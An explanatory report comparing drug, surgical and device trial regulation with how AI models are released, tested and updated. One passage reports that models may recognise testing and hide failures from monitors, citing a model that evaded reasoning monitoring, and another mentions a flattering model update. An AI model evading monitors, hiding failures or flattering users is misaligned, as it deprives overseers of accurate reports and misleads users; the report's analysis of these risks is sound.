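| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone who accepts the terms | Anything the terms allow and the classifiers let through | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Chosen partners | Defensive cybersecurity | Anthropic, with some US government control over access |
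| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Authorised security work | OpenAI |

The cyber tiers have stricter rules about use than iPLEDGE does. A customer who uses GPT-6 Cyber against somebody else's network breaks OpenAI's rules, while a doctor who prescribes isotretinoin for mild acne doesn't break the FDA's. But drug manufacturers must report to the FDA at set intervals on whether a safety programme is meeting its goals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often vetted customers misuse their models, so outsiders can't tell whether the vetting works.

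### Health advice from chatbots

Vetting is practical for cybersecurity because relatively few people need the most dangerous abilities, but many people ask AI models for health advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, an AI ethics researcher cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. Blocking these questions would take help away from people who may have no doctor to ask.

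Nobody planned or approved the use of general chatbots for therapy. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treated these chatbots as a typical limited-risk product, and that therapy then turned out to be one of their leading uses.

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent mostly from what the company claims, though it can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes general wellness software from this definition. OpenAI says its health features are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority.

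Companies have a reason to claim less for their products, because FDA review depends partly on a product's stated purpose. A start-up that builds and tests a chatbot to treat depression, and says plainly what it is for, will probably need FDA review, while a general chatbot can give the same person the same advice without it. Tobey and colleagues think some companies are avoiding the FDA by calling their products wellness tools. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

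A drug company can't take this route because it can't sell a drug until the FDA has approved at least one use. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising and unfair practices by chatbot companies, but it doesn't check the quality of their health advice before people rely on it.

Angus and colleagues concluded that generative tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework for device regulation". They thought such tools were more like health professionals than devices, and raised the possibility that states might one day license AI agents as digital physicians.

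An experiment led by Andrew Bean gives some reason to worry about unapproved advice. People who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios did no better than people who used their normal sources, although the same models did well on their own. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be easier for patients to use.

### The FDA's position in late 2026

The FDA has kept its existing approach, which is based on intended use and risk. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none that use generative AI. On 18 August it published a discussion paper on generative devices. The agency says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative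 AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds. The official in charge says the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA accepts that a generative device's intended use is hard to confine because users can ask open-ended questions and the answers vary. It suggests judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. To avoid having to test every possible question, it is also considering assessing such devices somewhat like doctors, with broad tests of competence followed by evidence from realistic clinical conditions. But people also trust doctors because they work under supervision for years after qualifying and can lose their licences, and the tests would not reproduce those safeguards.

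The FDA is asking whether advice to a patient is any less directive if it ends with "talk to your doctor", Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. This question applies directly to general chatbots. A patient may be less able than a clinician to spot a wrong answer, so the closing line probably does little for someone who already believes the advice.

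The paper doesn't change how general chatbots are regulated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the FDA not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The Chamber's legal argument is strong because the FDA can't rewrite the definition of a device, but Abinader has the better argument about risk, since a person with chest pain gets the same answer however the chatbot is marketed. Congress would probably have to settle the matter.

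In the meantime, developers could publish the most common high-stakes uses of their models, say which of these they have tested with real users, and list the ones where the model did badly. They can count uses in their own logs, whereas Radley and colleagues needed a survey of thousands of doctors to find out what drugs were prescribed for.

Few people would read such a list before asking about chest pain, so the findings would also have to change the model's answers. Making the model more cautious isn't a complete solution, because tools can send too many people to urgent care as well as too few, according to Mondaq's account of the FDA paper.

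## Frequent model updates and trial designs that allow change

A published list of a model's weaknesses would describe only the version the developer tested. A drug's active ingredient stays the same through years of trials and decades of sale, but AI developers replace their leading models within weeks. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after making Gemini 4 Argon widely available. A developer that kept up this pace for the one to four years of a Phase III trial would go through 26 to 104 versions.

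### How much evidence carries over

Evidence about one version of a model applies to the next only as far as the two are alike. Drug companies change their products too, usually by moving production or reformulating the tablet, and regulators can check whether the old evidence still applies. A company that copies an approved drug doesn't have to repeat the Phase III trials. It typically gives both products to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. The FDA generally accepts the copy if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. Because the molecule is the same, similar blood levels should have similar effects.

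AI has no comparable measurement. Two models with the same benchmark score can fail in different ways. Hindustan Times reports that Google built Carbon on the same safety systems as Argon, so test results for those systems probably carry over in part. But Google designed Carbon for harder and longer engineering problems, and its staff have seen the model run for days. OpenAI's experience with its own long-running model suggests that new kinds of failure appear on such tasks, so a clean record for Argon on shorter tasks would be weak evidence that Carbon is safe on longer ones.

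Even an improvement to a model makes old evidence less useful. Google said Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. If so, an error rate that a customer measured on Argon does not apply to Carbon.

A developer could freeze each model until the tests are finished, but few would wait that long. Another approach comes from medicine, where some trials can change while they are running.

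### Trials that change by preset rules

The FDA calls a trial adaptive if its design allows planned changes based on data from its own participants, according to *FDA Offers Guidance on Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019) from ACRP, a professional body for clinical researchers. Before the first patient joins, researchers write a protocol listing the possible changes and the rules for making them. Changes they think of after seeing a surprising result don't count as planned.

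The simplest adaptive trials stop early if the results cross a preset boundary. Others drop a dose that is doing badly, add a new treatment, or enrol more patients if the results vary more than expected. Some also give new patients a higher chance of getting the treatment that seems to be working.

Shifting allocation toward the treatment that is doing better can leave too few patients in the comparison group. In 1985, doctors at the University of Michigan published a trial of a machine that does the work of a newborn baby's lungs. Each success raised the chance that the next baby would get the machine. The first baby got it and survived, the second got ordinary care and died, and the next ten all got the machine and survived. Because the comparison group was one baby, doctors went on arguing about the result. A later British trial put 185 babies into two nearly equal groups, and 30 of 93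 died with the machine compared with 54 of 92 without it.

The FDA's 2019 guidance is still the final American text on adaptive designs. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of a newer draft by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA took comments until 1 December 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). E20 was still a draft after the ICH Assembly met in June 2026. The Assembly finalized a guideline on good clinical practice at that meeting, and its next meeting was due in mid-November, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. Existing national guidance stays valid until ICH finishes E20.

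ICH supports adaptive designs but wants companies to justify each change and make few changes in the large trials that confirm whether a drug works. If researchers adjust the size of a trial according to how well the drug is doing, and then analyse the data in the usual way, the chance of a false positive can more than double. Picking the treatment that looks best partway through also tends to exaggerate its benefit, because its lead is often partly due to chance. If five treatments are equally good, the one that looks best will on average appear about 1.2 standard errors better than it is.

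### RECOVERY and the shared control group

A platform trial is an ongoing trial that compares several treatments with a shared control group and lets researchers add or drop treatments by preset rules. RECOVERY, which began in British hospitals in March 2020, used this design to test Covid-19 treatments. Its first candidates included the cheap steroid dexamethasone, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and a pair of HIV drugs. Control patients received usual care.

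Testing several drugs against one shared control group takes far fewer patients than running a separate trial for each. Four separate trials with 1,000 patients in each group would need 8,000 patients. A single trial with 750 patients on each of the four drugs and 1,500 controls needs only 4,500 and gives equally precise comparisons, because 1/750 + 1/1,500 equals 1/1,000 + 1/1,000. With k treatments, the most efficient control group is √k times as large as each treatment group. RECOVERY assigned twice as many patients to usual care as to any one drug.

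In June 2020, about three months after the first patient joined, the researchers announced that dexamethasone saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on the drug had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care, or one fewer death for every 36 patients treated. The benefit was much larger for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance but didn't suggest a benefit.

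That month RECOVERY also stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine, which had not reduced deaths. The trial continued, and researchers added other drugs, including the arthritis drug tocilizumab, which did reduce deaths. They didn't need to recruit new hospitals or create new forms and committees each time. An AI developer with a new model every few weeks could use the same kind of permanent testing system.

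### I-SPY 2 and the arms that graduate

RECOVERY left many decisions about dropping treatments to its committees. I-SPY 2, a Phase II platform trial in breast cancer that began in 2010, has numerical rules for these decisions. Patients with high-risk tumours take drugs before surgery, and the main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains when surgeons operate. Researchers can measure this within months, whereas waiting to see whether the cancer returns could take years.

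A treatment "graduates" if, for at least one type of tumour, the data imply an 85% chance of success in a Phase III trial of 300 patients. It drops out if that chance falls below 10% for every type. Otherwise it stays in the trial until it reaches a maximum of about 120 patients. The trial also shifts its allocation so that a patient is more likely to get a drug that has been doing well against her type of tumour.

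One of the first graduates was a combination of two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, which advanced as a treatment for triple-negative breast cancer. The researchers estimated that the cancer would disappear in 51% of these patients if they took the combination, compared with 26% of controls. A later Phase III trial tested carboplatin with and without veliparib, adding each treatment to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. The cancer disappeared in 53% of patients who took all three drugs, 58% of those who took carboplatin and paclitaxel, and 31% of those who took paclitaxel alone. The benefit had come from carboplatin, and veliparib added nothing.

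AI updates also often combine several changes, such as a newly trained model, new instructions and new classifiers. Comparing the whole release with the previous one can't show which change helped or whether one change hid damage caused by another.

### Why the controls must come from the same period

When a treatment joins a platform trial late, researchers can compare it with all the controls so far or only with those who joined at the same time. Using all the controls gives a larger comparison group but can produce a false result.

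Suppose that 26% of control patients die in spring and 20% in autumn, because doctors have learned to treat the disease better. If a useless drug is added to the trial in autumn, 20% of the patients who take it will die too. If half of all controls joined in each season, their combined death rate is 23%, so comparing the drug with all controls would make it seem to prevent three deaths per 100 patients, slightly more than the 2.8 that dexamethasone really prevented.

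Usual care changed during RECOVERY, since most hospitals started giving dexamethasone to patients on oxygen once the trial's result for that drug came out. The trial therefore compared patients on each drug with controls randomised over the same period. Statisticians can also use earlier controls and estimate how much outcomes drifted, as I-SPY 2 has done, but the result then depends on that estimate. The FDA favoured controls from the same period in its 2023 draft guidance on trials of this kind. It has since revised the draft, according to RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*.

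The way people use AI changes faster than hospital care does. Students return to school in September, customers learn to give the model harder work, and attackers share new techniques. A developer that compares an updated model's results with last month's records can't separate the effect of the update from the effects of these changes.

### Treating each update as a new arm

A developer could run its releases as a platform trial in five steps:

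1. The version already in use is the control, and it stays available until the comparison ends.
2. Each update is a new arm. If the developer changes the model and its safeguards together, it tests them in separate arms where it safely can.
3. A random 1% of accounts get the update. The developer assigns whole accounts, because switching a customer's model between requests would disrupt the work and make it hard to tell which version caused a problem.
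4. Before the first account switches, the developer fixes what it will count, the limits for promotion and rollback, and the dates on which reviewers will compare the arms.
5. If the update passes, the developer widens it in stages but keeps a random group on the old version until the last check.

Several updates can share one control group, as the drugs did in the RECOVERY trial. With four updates, the control group should be about twice as large as the group testing each update.

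Software companies already do parts of this. In a canary release, engineers give an update to a small share of users and often roll it back automatically if errors rise. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update also had a control group, but it had no outcome measure for flattery.

A developer should be especially careful about changing the share of users assigned to each version. A system that automatically sent more users to the higher-rated version would have favoured the flattering model. The developer could count ratings only after a version has been shown to stay within its limits for harm.

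Comparing each update only with the last one also allows a model to get gradually worse. Suppose a developer promotes any update whose rate of serious errors is no more than 10% higher than its predecessor's. If every update raised the rate by the full 10%, a year of fortnightly updates would multiply it by 1.1²⁶, or about 12. Statisticians worry about the same problem when they test new drugs against older ones. The developer can prevent it by also comparing each update with a fixed reference version and limiting how much worse than that version an update can be.

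### What the comparison would catch and miss

The method is good at catching common failures. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the rate of some failure from p to 2p, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The difference between the two rates must then be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. With n tasks in each group, one standard error is about √(3p/n), so each group needs about 23.5/p tasks.

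The table assumes that a product handles 10 million tasks a day and that 1% of them go to the update.

| Failure rate in the old version | Tasks needed in each group | Time at 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | About 6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | About 2.4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | About 24 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | About 8 months |

In two weeks, the update would handle 1.4 million tasks. If the tasks are independent, that is enough to detect a doubling of a failure that happens about once in 60,000 tasks. If each account contributes 1,000 tasks, and those tasks are as correlated as in the earlier examples (r = 0.01), a doubling is detectable only for failures that happen at least about once in 5,400 tasks. For rarer failures, a model used for only two weeks would be replaced before there was enough data to tell whether it was worse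 than the previous one.

The developer could move faster by giving the update to 10% of accounts instead of 1%, but then ten times as many people would encounter any common failure on the first day. It can reduce that risk by starting at 1% for a few hours, when common failures would show up, and then expanding the release.

The comparison also detects only differences between the old and new versions. If they share a flaw, both arms fail equally often, and the update passes. The same happens if an attacker can break both versions. Deliberate misuse would probably be uncommon in a 1% arm anyway, because few people would have had time to study the new model. Red-teaming before the release is therefore still necessary.

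Some harm spreads between the arms. If an agent in the update arm puts a security hole in code that everyone uses, customers in the control arm are harmed too, and comparing the arms understates the harm the update causes. A count of harm to customers would also miss harm to anyone else.

ICH warns that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when patients join quickly compared with the time their outcomes take to appear. AI products closely fit this description, since a developer can enrol a million people in a day but may need months to notice a slow harm. To study slow effects, a developer could keep a small random group on one version for six months. These people would miss later improvements and security fixes, so they should be asked for consent first.

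When a model can recognise that it is being tested, randomised live traffic has an advantage over laboratory tests because the requests are real. But the comparison could still miss bad behaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances. A model might also hide its failures from the monitor that counts them, and the arm with the better record could then be the one that hid more failures. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, so this risk isn't purely theoretical.

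### Changes the regulator reviews in advance

The FDA already has a procedure for some AI products that change after approval. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the maker can make the changes in the plan without a new review each time. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

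In the plan, the maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might let the maker release a version retrained on images from a new type of scanner, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of cases and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

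This is similar to the rules of a platform trial, with a regulator checking the rules beforehand. A general-purpose model has no comparable intended use, so the plan loses its clearest boundary. A new frontier model also changes thousands of abilities at once, including some its developer hasn't thought to measure, and no one could list them all.

A developer's plan could set limits on what counts as a minor update. Officials would need such limits to apply the American AI Security Act to substantially modified models. A developer and its regulator could agree that an update may go ahead if its scores on tests of dangerous abilities rise by less than a set amount and its failure rates stay within the limits of the fixed reference version. Any other update would need a full review.

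It's unclear which side of the line Carbon would have fallen on. Hindustan Times reports that it scored 71% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 68% for Argon. That three-point improvement may be trivial, or it may include the few abilities that attackers most want, so the plan would need tests of particular abilities as well as an overall score.

### A proposal for medical AI that never stops changing

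*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025), a proposal in *npj Digital Medicine*, would go further than a list of approved changes. Hospitals usually freeze an AI model's parameters when they start using it. Rosenthal and colleagues call this the linear model of deployment and think it suits language models badly, because these models can learn from their users and their results depend on the interface and on how well staff have learned to use them. A hospital may also soon run many models that affect one another, which would make it impractical to test each one alone.

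In a design called dynamic deployment, the trial tests the whole system, including the model, the staff, the interface and the method of updating. The system keeps changing in response to patients' outcomes, the time doctors spend on notes, expert reviews and A/B tests. The hospital trains, uses and monitors the system at the same time. A company that supplies a model may already be doing this, though without patients' outcomes to learn from.

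Rosenthal and colleagues argue that medicine has done something similar for more than 30 years in some Phase I trials, where a statistical model learns from each patient's reaction and updates the rule for assigning the next patients. They suggest that existing rules for adaptive trials could therefore cover medical AI without entirely new regulation.

Adaptive Phase I trials are a weaker precedent for dynamic deployment than its proponents suggest. In such a trial, researchers update the statistical model as results come in, but the drug stays the same, so the trial ends with evidence about a product that doctors can go on using. In dynamic deployment the product itself changes, so a year's average would combine results from versions that no longer exist, and a good average could hide one bad month.

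When a model is updated often, a trial can test the updating process. Researchers could compare patient outcomes at hospitals that let their system keep learning with outcomes at hospitals that don't. The results would remain useful as the model changed, as long as the hospital kept the same updating process. Rosenthal and colleagues want control groups where possible but would also allow deployments without them.

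They accept that the approach doesn't suit everything. Reading medical images is predictable enough that continual learning may add little, and the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots or systems that act without human supervision. An AI agent that works alone for days also acts without supervision, so this exception covers many of the uses of frontier models that cause the most concern.

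Hospitals often can't adjust the leading models themselves because vendors keep the parameters private, so the most important update a hospital receives may be one the vendor makes. The hospital then needs enough notice to run the new version alongside the old one on its own cases, and continued access to the old version if the new one does worse.

### Drug trials with shorter gaps between phases

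Drug testing is also becoming more continuous. In April 2026, the FDA announced that two drug companies had started trials in which they report results to the agency while the trial is still running. AstraZeneca's is a Phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's is an early trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA agreed with each company in advance which signals to report, and it has received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial. It planned to choose participants by August for a larger pilot.

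Companies normally compile a phase's data and send it to the FDA after the phase ends, and development usually pauses before the next phase. The FDA wants to shorten or remove that pause and eventually run continuous trials across all phases. Its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said the change could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The agency will monitor high-level signs of safety and benefit without collecting every patient's data.

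When a drug sponsor automatically sends the FDA a few agreed signals during a trial, the boundaries between phases become looser, but the molecule stays fixed and the regulator learns more during the trial than it used to. A fast AI release usually removes the pause between stages without adding an outside reviewer. An AI developer could copy the FDA's approach by agreeing on a few signals with a regulator and sending them automatically during a preview.

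The pause also gives time to reflect on earlier results. In the draft published by the FDA, ICH cautions that replacing a sequence of trials with one complicated adaptive trial can leave less opportunity for this. Faster reporting removes the wait for data to arrive, but it can't make slow side effects, such as the liver failure in the fialuridine trial, appear sooner.

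## Staged evaluation of surgery, devices and medical AI

Surgeons have long had to test treatments that change during testing. Since 2009 they have had a staged framework for this, and researchers who test AI tools in hospitals now use similar stages.

### Why drug phases fit surgery badly

Unlike the effect of a tablet, the result of an operation depends on the surgeon and the rest of the team. According to *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, surgeons also refine a new technique and its instruments as they gain experience. Strong preferences among surgeons and patients can make it hard to assign operations at random.

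Surgeons' learning alone can change the outcome of a trial. Suppose a new technique causes complications in 20% of a surgeon's first 20 operations and 10% of later ones, while the established technique causes them in 15%. If 20 surgeons each perform 20 of the new operations, the complication rate will be 20% and the new technique will look worse than the established one. If four surgeons each perform 100, the rate will be 12% and it will look better. Both trials have 400 patients on the new technique, and both results are accurate for the surgeons who took part.

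Surgeons can't wait until everyone has learned a new technique before evaluating it, because by then it may be in general use. Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, name vaginal mesh and metal-on-metal hip replacements as products that became widespread before doctors recognised their risks.

### The IDEAL framework

IDEAL stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. The framework dates from 2009 and was updated in 2019, according to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. A version for devices, IDEAL-D, puts more weight on work before the first patient is treated, which the framework calls stage 0.

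| Stage | Patients | Aim | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Pre-clinical | None | Find faults on simulators, animals or the laboratory bench | Test results and design changes |
| 1: Idea | Fewer than ten, carefully chosen | Show that the procedure is possible | Each case, including failures |
| 2a: Development | Usually a few dozen, often at one hospital | Reach a stable technique | Every case in order, and every change with its reason |
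| 2b: Exploration | More patients at several hospitals | Agree on the technique and on who should have it | Results, differences between patients, and surgeons' learning |
| 3: Assessment | Enough for a comparison, usually randomised | Compare it with standard treatment | Planned outcomes for both groups |
| 4: Long-term study | Ordinary patients | Find rare and late harms | Continuing results in a registry |

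*Plans to accelerate innovation in health systems are less than IDEAL* notes that the first use of a new procedure may be accidental or forced on the surgeon. IDEAL therefore recommends that surgeons tell their hospital about it and publish failures as well as successes, so that others don't repeat the failures.

Stage 2a differs most from a drug trial. Drug trial protocols are meant to prevent unplanned changes, whereas surgeons in stage 2a are expected to make them and write them down. They register a plan, report every consecutive patient, and say when and why they changed the technique. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes how Dutch surgeons did this for a new way of removing the oesophagus. After each operation, they used an online form covering its four parts to record how satisfied they were with particular steps and what to improve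 next time.

Surgeons can also plot their learning. If they expect complications in 15% of cases, they add 0.85 to a running total after each operation with a complication and subtract 0.15 after each one without. The line tends to climb when results are worse than expected, level off when they match expectations, and fall when they are better. In stage 2b, these plots help researchers judge when enough surgeons are ready for a randomised trial.

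Olivier and colleagues found 425 changes in 76 of the 104 IDEAL studies they reviewed. Two thirds were changes to the procedure, including 54 cases where surgeons switched to another operation or abandoned the procedure. The rest were changes to devices or patient selection. About 70% of stage 2a studies reported changes, compared with a third of stage 2b studies. The techniques may have settled by then, or the surgeons may have stopped recording changes.

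Only six of these 104 studies were randomised trials, and more than 40% didn't say how many surgeons took part. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies, 12 of which mentioned no approval from an ethics committee or similar body. The surgeons in both reviews had chosen to follow IDEAL, so reporting elsewhere is probably worse.

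### One operation from cadavers to a randomised trial

Transanal total mesorectal excision (TaTME) is an operation for rectal cancer in which the surgeon works partly upwards through the anus, which gives a better view of a tumour low in a narrow pelvis. Surgeons tried an early form on cadavers in 2007, according to *Clinical Status and Future Prospects of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision*, and the first report of the new approach appeared in 2010.

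*Clinical integration and evolution of transanal total mesorectal excision* (Penna, Hirst and colleagues, 2015) describes stage 2a at a hospital in Oxford. Over 29 operations, the surgeons switched to a more stable access port, added a device that cleared smoke and kept the working space open, and changed how they rejoined the bowel. After 20 cases, they began using two teams at once, which shortened the operation.

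Many hospitals then took up TaTME and sent their results to registries. In an international registry of 2,653 cancer patients, cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue in only about 4% of cases. This early result looked reassuring, but few registries yet had good data on whether the cancer came back.

Norway's cancer registry showed that rectal cancer returned more often after transanal total mesorectal excision (TaTME) than after other operations. *The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision* (Fearnhead, Acheson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the cancer had returned in the pelvis in 7.6% of 157 Norwegian TaTME patients after a median of 19.5 months. The estimated rate at 2.4 years was 11.6%, compared with 2.4% for other operations, even though the TaTME patients had less threatening tumours. Norway suspended the use of TaTME for rectal cancer.

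In 2020 the ACPGBI, the British and Irish association of bowel surgeons, recommended pausing the training of surgeons at new hospitals until the data justified resuming it, with no set end date. It also recommended limiting the operation to hospitals that did at least 25 a year and having outsiders review the registry. By contrast, Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research on its successors has a fixed length of 14 days.

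The randomised evidence has since been more favourable to TaTME. According to *Essential updates 2022–2023*, the Chinese TaLaR trial assigned 1,115 patients to TaTME or keyhole surgery and found similar complications and similar success in removing the tumour. In its three-year results, published in *JAMA* in 2025, the local recurrence rate was 3.6% for TaTME and 4.4% for keyhole surgery.

The TaLaR surgeons were experienced and their patients were selected, which may partly explain why their results differed from Norway's. Inexperience can't easily explain all of Norway's results, because recurrences occurred at all four of its busier hospitals. Surgeons suspected that cancer cells had leaked from the rectum during the operation, and advocates of TaTME began closing the rectum with two rings of stitches instead of one. Without a record of such changes, nobody could tell whether two sets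 of results came from the same version of the operation.

### Drug phases mapped onto medical AI

An AI tool that advises doctors also depends on its users and can change after testing. Researchers have proposed stages for such tools since at least 1975, when Edward Shortliffe and Randall Davis set out eight steps from defining a system's goals to its release. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), Park, Jackson and colleagues, all IBM employees, directly compared such stages with the phases of drug trials.

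| Phase | Drugs | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop the compound and test it on animals | Study users' needs, check the data, build and test the algorithm |
| 1 | Find the dose and the toxic effects | Set the algorithm's thresholds and check that people can use it |
| 2 | Look for early effects and side effects | Have intended users try it under controlled conditions in a medical setting |
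| 3 | Test the benefit in a large trial | Test whether patients do better when staff use it |
| 4 | Watch for harms after approval | Watch for falling accuracy and new harms |

The threshold in Phase 1 is similar to a dose. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in many American hospitals, on patients at one health system. At the threshold they studied, it missed 67% of sepsis cases but still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but interrupted staff more often.

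Park and colleagues think the comparison with drugs fails in two ways. First, AI advice affects patients only through what someone does with it, and a user may ignore good advice or trust bad advice too much. A Phase III trial should therefore compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than the tool with clinicians. Second, a system that keeps learning may need tests from several phases at once. They also recommend against developers evaluating their own tools, especially in later phases.

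These labels can mislead, because there is no agreed way to match trial phases to stages of AI testing. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine*, from a European research group, equates tests on outside data with Phases I and II. Under that scheme, a tool could pass "Phase II" using only old records, before any doctor had used it.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the AI system runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its output, so it can't affect care. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how often the system disagrees with clinicians, whether the data it needs arrive, and when its safety checks trigger. Under this proposal, the criteria for the next step would be set beforehand, and a good silent trial alone would not justify live use.

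A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto showed why this stage matters with a model that predicted which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. A score of 1 means it always ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The team traced the fall to differences in the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

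The failed version did not affect any baby's treatment, so a silent trial exposes patients to even less risk than a Phase I trial. But it does not show how doctors react to the advice, which is the effect that Park and colleagues consider most distinctive of medical AI.

### DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Three reporting guidelines cover the stages in which the system affects care. They list what researchers should disclose but don't set a standard the system must meet.

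DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist published in 2022, covers small early studies of AI in live use. Baptiste Vasey and colleagues wrote it after consulting 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*. Researchers should name the exact version of the system and report any change during the study, with its date, its reason and what happened to the results afterwards. These requirements closely match those for the surgical record in stage 2a.

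DECIDE-AI also treats the users as participants. A report should state who they were, how the researchers chose and trained them, how much they used the system, and when and why they disagreed with it. It should also list significant errors from the AI's advice, the surrounding software or the users, and describe how each error affected or could have affected patients.

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, extend older guidelines for randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, the plan should describe the system, how it fits into care and how staff will handle its inputs and outputs. The report should describe how people worked with the AI and the skills they needed, and analyse the AI's errors.

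| Step in medical AI | Closest IDEAL stage | Can it affect care? | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored data | 0 | No | None of these three |
| Silent trial | 0 | No | None of these three |
| Small live study | 1 to 2b | Yes | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | 3 | Yes | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |
| Routine use | 4 | Yes | None of these three |

### MASAI: AI in breast screening

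The MASAI trial in Sweden is one of the strongest examples of stage 3 for medical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by the program Transpara. The program scored each woman's images from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scoring up to 9 while two read those scoring 10. It also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

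The researchers planned a safety check after about 80,000 women and set a minimum cancer detection rate beforehand. The AI group met this minimum, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. Over the whole trial, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers and the others found 262. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

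Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some would never have caused harm. This is a particular concern for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

The final results appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was a rate 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met that standard.

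The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The gap of 11 cases is smaller than the standard error of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial also did not measure deaths. It tested one version of Transpara in one Swedish region, and the maker had released newer versions before the final results came out.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problems, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to read, and red for a problem the clinician should look at before going on.

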